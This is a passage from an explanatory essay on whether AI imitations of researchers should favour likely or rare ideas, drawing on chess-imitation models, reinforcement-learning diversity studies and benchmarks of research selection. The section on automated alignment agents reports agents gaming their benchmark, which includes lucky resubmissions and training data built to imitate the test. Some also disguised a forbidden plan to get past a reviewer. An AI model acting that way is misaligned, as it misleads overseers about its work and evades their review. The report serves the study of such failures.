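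### Maia and the mistakes of individual players

Chess offers unusually good evidence on whether people's errors are slips or habits, because some players have left records of tens of thousands of games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine models that predict the move a person would play rather than the best one. Each model learned from players in one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900 and was most accurate for players near that band. Among weakened versions of Stockfish, the stronger ones predicted nearly everyone better, even weak players, so weakening a good program did not make it err the way people do.

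Maia also plays better than the people it imitates. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* explains that each model aims for the average move at its level, so playing the 1100 version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players, who "tend to average out their idiosyncratic mistakes". Lichess has shown this version with a rating of 1582 in a slow game, but that rating also depends on who chooses to play the bot and at what speed, so it measures the effect only roughly.

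Favouring likely outputs doesn't remove every mistake, because sometimes the most likely output is itself a mistake. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single model that takes the player's rating as an input. It collected over a million positions in which the model's most probable move was a blunder (a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points) at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. In these positions, lowering the temperature to zero for a weak player would make the blunder certain.

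Jiao and colleagues could still get good moves out of the model. They could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in its internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into a move, to choose the best move. In the rating band below 1200, the model then chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The retraining corrected the habitual errors, but it needed examples of the right answer, and the resulting model no longer imitated a weak player. Because Jiao and colleagues selected positions where the likeliest move was a blunder, their figures don't show how common such positions are.

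A mistake that is typical of weak players in general may still be rare for one of them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted Maia to 400 individual players. With enough data, the personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the best general one. With too little, they were worse:

| Games by the player | Best general model | Personal model |
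|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then gave the personal models 100 games by an unknown player and picked the model that predicted the moves best. It belonged to the right player 98.3% of the time. When they used only the player's blunders, the figure rose to 98.9%. People's mistakes are therefore partly personal habits, and a personal model will reproduce them.

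This doesn't mean most blunders are habitual. The paper counts about 35% of moves as blunders, so 100 games would contain roughly a thousand of them. With that many examples, a faint pattern is enough to identify someone. The models also predicted blunders less accurately than good moves, as we would expect if many blunders were slips.

Some apparent slips have causes that a model can learn. The largest version of Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, predicts 57.1% of moves on a standard test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and a previous best of 55.9%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports a model that also uses the players' clock times. On a different test, it beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were nearly out of time. Maia-3's training had left out most such moves,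 but scrambling the new model's clock information removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points. Clock information can thus make some hurried mistakes predictable, so giving an imitator more information about a person's circumstances may let sharpening keep errors it would otherwise remove.

Newer methods need much less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts Maia-2 to a new player with a method called Maia4All, which needs only about 20 games according to *Matilda* (2026). Maia4All first learns from players with long records, then uses them as a starting point for someone new. An imitator of a researcher would probably also have to start from other people's records, and might pick up their habits.

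A change can also improve one measure of how well a model imitates an individual player while worsening another. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) imitated 16 leading players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov. Adding a search through possible continuations cut the share of exactly matched moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought the overall mix of moves closer to the player's, reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. For comparison, two sets of the player's own games differed by 0.046. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that the search may simply have smoothed the distribution. Without search, they always took the most probable move, so the comparison doesn't show whether plain sampling would have matched the players' variety even better.

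*Amadeus* (2026) tests models of individual players on whole games. It withholds from training all the games that a group of players played against each other, has the models of those players play each other, and compares the results with the withheld games. This test could reveal a model that predicts single moves well but makes fewer slips than the player it imitates.

### When the unlikely approach is worth more

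In chess, where a program can judge the quality of moves, most of the benefit of sharpening comes from avoiding errors. A researcher choosing an approach may gain more from finding something unusual. In the four-approach example, A is the most likely approach and is worth 2, while D is the least likely and is worth 10. The mode is therefore worth 2, and a faithful draw is worth 2.9 on average. If the values of A and D were swapped, the mode would be worth 10 and a faithful draw 5.3.

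The effect of a small change in temperature has a simple formula. Write p for the researcher's probabilities, v for the worth of each approach and b for 1/T. The sharpened distribution q is proportional to p^b, and q changes with b at the rate q(ln p − Σ q ln p). The average worth of a draw therefore changes at the rate

Σ q v ln p − (Σ q v)(Σ q ln p),

which is the covariance between the worth of an approach and the logarithm of its probability. At T = 1 this is −0.73 with the original values and +1.25 with the swapped ones. Lowering the temperature slightly makes the average draw worse in the first case and better in the second.

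The answer can also change with the number of attempts. Suppose A is worth 5 and the other values stay the same, with D still worth 10. If a perfect selector keeps the best of several attempts, the results are:

| Attempts | Always the mode | Faithful draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

Here the mode is better for someone who will read only one proposal, but variety is better if they will read two. Partial sharpening can be worse than either. A single draw at a temperature of 0.5 is worth only 4.0 on average.

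### One attempt against many

Researchers have measured this tradeoff in reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. They compare how often a single attempt is right with how often at least one of several attempts is right.

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 27.5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

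Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that training models with an automatic check on answers in mathematics and database queries made them more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but often less likely than the original model to solve it at least once in many attempts. Models trained with the usual reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

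The remedy uses forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence to keep the model close to its original answers on problems it already solved reliably. It applies no penalty on harder problems, so the model can explore. This improved both single-attempt and many-attempt success over standard training. Training can therefore improve average performance without losing rare solutions.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a penalty is not enough. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty fails if one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to the penalty's weight. In their experiments, accuracy first rose and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, including one with each penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies. If they are right, concentrating on one strategy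 eventually harms single-attempt success too. Prompting the model with several strategies, and keeping any one from dominating, prevented the drop.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, aim for a distribution that removes wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. If only B and D would solve the researcher's problem, this distribution would give B 75% and D 25%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Lowering the temperature would instead favour A, which doesn't work, and make D rarer.

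They tested methods of approaching this target on proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Methods closer to reverse KL did best with one attempt, and methods closer to forward KL did best with 256. A developer could choose a compromise, but no setting was best at both. The target also requires a way to check answers, which a person choosing between untested research ideas may not have.

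Some of the lost variety may be harmless. If a puzzle has six correct solutions, a model that always gives the same one has still solved it. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this kind of loss with a benchmark of problems that each have several correct solutions. A program checks whether an answer is right and which solution it uses. They measure variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ.

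The outputs of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, became less varied after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before this training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the methods.

Much stronger models were also highly repetitive. Across the first three difficulty levels, frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. The most varied of the very small models answered 27% correctly, and its correct answers differed 57% of the time. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions on average, even 512 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol produced only one to four different solutions. Raising the temperature sometimes uncovered more solutions and sometimes reduced accuracy.

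d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and variety across three sizes of model. It suggests that practising rare solutions can help even someone who wants just one correct answer, though equal practice would not preserve the proportions in which a particular person would use them.

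These experiments concern the effects of training, which differ from those of lowering the temperature. Reinforcement learning can make an initially unlikely answer common if it earns a reward, while a lower temperature always favours answers that were already likely. A model imitating a researcher at a low temperature could therefore lose rare solutions without gaining much accuracy.

### Sameness in generated ideas

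Answers to open-ended requests narrow in a similar way. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave only about 18 different shades when asked 100 times to name a shade of blue. The paper also cites earlier work that found strong similarities between different models' answers to open-ended questions, so asking several models may not restore all the missing variety.

The paper's training method has one model answer the same request in six numbered roles. It rewards an answer for differing in meaning from the most similar of the other five, but only if a separate model scores that answer above a quality threshold. Without that condition, the model could earn rewards for irrelevant answers. After training, the model named 40 shades of blue. One measure of variety rose by about 156% on tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, and the average score on general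 ability tests rose by 10.3 percentage points.

This is evidence that a model's answers can become more varied without the model becoming less capable. It is weaker evidence about finding better research ideas, because the variety score measures how far apart answers are in meaning, and two proposals could be far apart and both useless. An experiment on research ideas would also have to measure how good the best few were, as Girotra and colleagues did with product ideas.

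We can't infer how varied an imitation of one researcher should be from the variety across many users' requests. If a researcher proposes the same approach to nearly every problem, a faithful imitator should too. Training the imitator to produce six different approaches might yield a better collection of ideas, but several might not be ideas the researcher would have had.

### Finding out which case holds

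For problems with known answers, a tester could check whether a researcher repeats the same mistakes. In the earlier table, two wrong answers from the first researcher would match one time in six, while two from the second would always match. The researcher might remember a question, so the tester would need new problems that invite the same error. If wrong answers rarely match, sharpening should help, but if they usually match, the researcher needs correcting and a lower temperature will make the imitation worse.

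For research proposals, the covariance formula suggests a more direct test. A tester could collect ideas whose worth is now known and check whether the imitator gives the better ones higher probabilities. The tester would have to compare only ideas that answer the same question. Easy questions have answers that are both likely and good, so pooling them with hard questions could make likely answers look better even if the best answers to every hard question were unlikely. The imitator also must not have learned the outcomes, or it could give an idea a high probability because the idea later became famous.

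Such a test would need a long record. If one idea in fifty accounts for most of the value of a researcher's work, a record of 100 ideas would contain about two such ideas, and the result could depend on whether those two happened to be likely or unlikely. Published work would also give a biased answer, because it leaves out most dropped ideas.

A tester could avoid part of this problem by running the imitator at several temperatures and having experts judge the proposals without knowing which temperature produced them. The experts should report both the average quality and the quality of the best proposal in groups of different sizes. If a low temperature gives better single proposals on average but a worse best proposal in groups of ten, the right setting depends on how many proposals someone will read. The result would apply to this imitator on this kind of task, and a better imitator might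 behave differently.

Favouring likely outputs can help with one part of a project and hurt another. Suppose a proof needs 20 routine steps, and at each step the researcher is right 95% of the time and otherwise makes one of five slips, each with probability 1%. A faithful imitator would get the whole proof right 36% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it would get each step right 99.94% of the time and the whole proof right about 99% of the time. But if the proof first requires choosing approach D, the same temperature reduces the chance of that choice from 10% to 3.3%. A developer could choose the approach at temperature 1 and carry out the steps at a lower one, provided the researcher's mistakes in those steps are slips and not habits.

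## Whether the best idea can be recognized among many

Sampling an imitated researcher many times makes approach D likely to turn up, but someone still has to recognize D as the good one. In the earlier example, best-of-10 averaged 7.6 only because the selector always picked the best draw. A selector that picked at random from the ten would average 2.9, the same as a single draw. The value of a wide spread of ideas therefore depends on how well someone can tell the good ones from the bad, which is much easier in some kinds of research than in others.

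### Work with a reliable check

A proof checker such as Lean is close to a perfect selector. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time.

Alignment research rarely has a proof checker, but some of it has measurable goals. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did not imitate any particular person.

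For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results. A method's overall score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

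The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. If the methods had no effect, all ten would do so only about once in a thousand times.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each and could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

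Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. There were only about four human ideas per failure. If human and agent ideas had the same distribution of quality, the agents would have the best one in 97% of cases and would win on all seven failures 83% of the time. The result is good evidence that making many attempts and checking them works better than making a few without checking, but weak evidence about whether the typical agent idea was better than the typical human one.

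Repeated testing seems to have mattered more than a wide spread of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a well-known approach. Across the ten failures, the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. The 30 runs that Chen and colleagues started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

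In two further runs, agents could test only methods that a judge model rated as novel. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour in conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With a quick and fairly reliable check, agents can start from an ordinary idea and improve it, so they depend less on starting with a rare one.

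### Judging proposals in advance

A proposal about the risks of future AI systems may take months to carry out, and even then nobody may know whether it was worthwhile, so someone has to judge it in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this as well as experienced researchers.

Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

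The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The weakest model scored about 41%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

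Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but they most resemble best-of-n, in which the selector compares several answers to one question.

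The human figure also needs some interpretation, because it measures agreement between researchers. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which equals 77% when a is 87%. By the same reasoning, a model that agrees with a researcher's choice 60% of the time is right 64% of the time. But researchers may also share a mistaken enthusiasm, in which case they will agree more often than they are right. The benchmark has no record of how the proposals turned out, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

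The 77% also applies only to clear cases. Researchers who judged proposals alone agreed on just 53% of pairs from the same question when Baig and colleagues did not filter for confidence. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, but more came from different expectations about how well a technique would work. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models wrote little and could not search the web. An expert who spent a day on each proposal might select much better, but could not do this for a hundred proposals.

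### Learning from results

Models have done better at judging ideas when they could learn from actual results. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had performed better, and gave it a tool that searched earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, this system was right 77% of the time.

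Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That slightly understates its performance, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. Still, the fine-tuning clearly made a large difference.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language-model research and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Even the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached only 60% overall. The system's seven-pair lead could partly be luck, but the experts did surprisingly badly. If each expert had independently been right 60% of the time, their majority would have been right 68% of the time.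 Either they could hardly predict these results at all, or they tended to make the same mistakes. For example, mathematically complex ideas that did not work often misled them.

So a model can select ideas better than experts can, at least when it has thousands of outcomes to learn from and the outcome is a benchmark score. Open-ended alignment research has no such record, and the substitutes have drawbacks. *TastyBench* used the rate at which papers gather citations, which frontier models predicted badly, but it suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a project's value. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a more direct approach in biology, asking models to predict whether experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. This measures foresight instead of agreement, but 21 results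 is a small sample, and each one required a real experiment.

### One strong idea among eight

Small differences in a selector's accuracy compound over repeated comparisons. Suppose one of eight ideas is much better than the rest, and a selector compares them in pairs, keeping the winner of each pair until one idea remains. The strong idea has to win three comparisons in a row. If errors are independent, a selector that is right 60% of the time picks it with probability 0.6³, or about 22%.

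| Ideas left | Random choice | 60% selector | 77% selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 59% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 22% | 46% |

Even the 77% selector would keep the strong idea less than half the time. At 53%, the rate at which researchers agreed before discussion, a selector would keep it 15% of the time, hardly better than chance.

This example assumes that the strong idea is among the eight. When the ideas are draws from the researcher in the earlier example, D may not appear at all, or it may appear more than once. Suppose that the selector prefers D to any other approach with the stated accuracy. The chance that D wins is then:

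| Draws | Random choice | 60% selector | 77% selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 10% | 16% | 31% | 57% |
| 64 | 10% | 26% | 69% | 99.9% |

More draws help even a weak selector here, but slowly. A 60% selector with 64 draws does worse than a 77% selector with eight.

These tables assume that a selector's errors are independent, but a model that overrates a certain kind of proposal will probably do so in every round. At the opposite extreme, a 60% selector might always recognize 60% of strong ideas and never recognize the other 40%. A strong idea would then survive the tournament 60% of the time instead of 22%, but running the tournament again would not recover the ones it had missed.

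### Picking the selector's mistakes

An idea can win because it is good or because the selector overrates it. Suppose that a selector's score for each idea is the idea's worth plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between score and worth, the selector puts two random ideas in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 77% to a correlation of 0.75. (A selector that reached these accuracies only on clear cases, as in TASTE, would have a lower correlation over all ideas.)

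Real worth accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in scores. When an idea scores well above average, the same share of its advantage over the average is real, on average, and the rest is error. Error makes up 90% of the winner's advantage with the 60% selector and 44% with the 77% selector. These shares don't depend on the number of ideas, but the winner's advantage grows as ideas are added, so its score becomes more inflated.

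The average gain in real worth is ρ times what a perfect selector would achieve. A perfect selector gains 1.42 standard deviations of worth by choosing from eight ideas, and 2.51 by choosing from 100. The 60% selector gains only 0.77 from 100 ideas, while the 77% selector gains 1.07 from eight. Improving the selector can therefore increase the gain more than drawing over ten times as many samples.

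If the ideas' real worth and the errors in scoring them are both normally distributed, more ideas never make the selected one worse on average. But if a few worthless ideas get enormously inflated scores, while real worth varies only moderately, the winner of a very large sample will usually be one of those few, and its average worth falls back towards that of an ordinary idea. If instead a few ideas are enormously valuable and the scoring errors are moderate, the valuable ideas still stand out. An alignment team hoping for one exceptional idea is counting on the second case, but a persuasive argument with a hidden flaw is an example of the first.

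Even benchmark scores contain random error, and picking the highest score can select for it. The benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study had about 200 test examples each. At that size, the score of a model that is right about half the time has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If 150 equally good methods were each scored on one such benchmark, with independent errors, the top score would be about 9 points too high through luck alone. Combining several benchmarks reduces this error, and luck could not explain the largest gains in the study.

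Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

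Selection can also exploit a weak check even when nobody is trying to cheat. The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general ability, but the check for this could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods passed, but each lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. We would expect this if raising the safety score often reduced something the check could barely detect.

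A developer can limit such problems by measuring the winner with a test that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues used their conversation audit this way in the main experiments, and the chosen methods still did better than no training on almost every failure. In a later trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, not far below the released model's 72%. Some of the 65% may be due to luck, because they had also used the audit to choose that version.

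The danger is greater when a system is trained to score well with the selector, as with the dialogue models that learned to exploit their judge. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to reward models that generate ideas. In their tests, the predictor showed only a slight preference for longer ideas, and adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not make it choose them. But training a generator on the predictor's verdicts would reward it for exploiting any weakness those tests missed.

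### Keeping a short list

A selector that cannot find the best idea may still be able to discard many of the others. In the tournament with eight ideas, the 60% selector picks the strong idea as the winner only 22% of the time, but keeps it among the last four 60% of the time. If an expert who is right 77% of the time then takes over, the strong idea wins in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.77²). An expert who judged the whole tournament would find it in 46% of cases, but would have to make seven comparisons instead of three.

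A short list is also a compromise between a faithful set of samples and a single best guess. It leaves room for less likely ideas, but someone can still read all of it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench to score such lists. The benchmark covers 52 topics in machine learning, such as reinforcement learning and medical imaging, at 12 monthly dates. For each topic and date, a model uses only earlier papers to produce up to five ranked ideas. The benchmark then searches for matches among papers that appeared over roughly the next four months.

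For each idea, another model judges the ten papers closest to it in meaning. A paper counts as a match if it addresses nearly the same problem with nearly the same method and at least partly carries out the core idea. Each paper can support only one idea on a list, so a model gains little by listing the same idea five times. These are the results for three models that worked from a short summary of recent papers, the most successful of the prompting methods:

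| Model | Lists with at least one match | Share of the five places matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2% | 17.2% |

For GPT-4.1, keeping five ideas instead of one chosen at random raises the chance of at least one match from about 30% to 76%. The chance would be 83% if matches were independent, so matches tend to occur together, probably because some topics are easier to forecast than others or because ideas on the same list resemble one another.

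The high scores of Qwen2.5, an older and smaller model, are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues had a model rate how specific a sample of the ideas were, without showing it the later papers. Qwen2.5's ideas were considerably broader than GPT-4.1's. Across the sample, the broadest ideas matched a later paper 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from breadth. A proposal to "make language models more reliable" would match many papers but give a researcher nothing to work on. The matching is also not very reliable, since people who judged matches in an earlier version of the study agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

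IdeaForecastBench tests forecasts of what a research community will do, so its scores are not evidence about imitating one researcher. Each list had an average of 313 later papers to match, while one person might publish only one or two in the same period, so a list that described a researcher's thinking perfectly could match nothing. Someone could adapt the test to an individual by covering several years of their work.

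The benchmark also rewards a list for containing ideas that somebody will soon publish. This suits a user who wants to know where a field is heading, but an alignment team could get many of those ideas by waiting. The team gains more from ideas that nobody else would pursue, which this kind of score counts as failures. A list of the researcher's three most probable approaches, A, B and C, leaves out D. If the team instead gave one of the three places to the approach that a selector rated most worthwhile, D would have a chance of reaching a reader even if the selector was often wrong.
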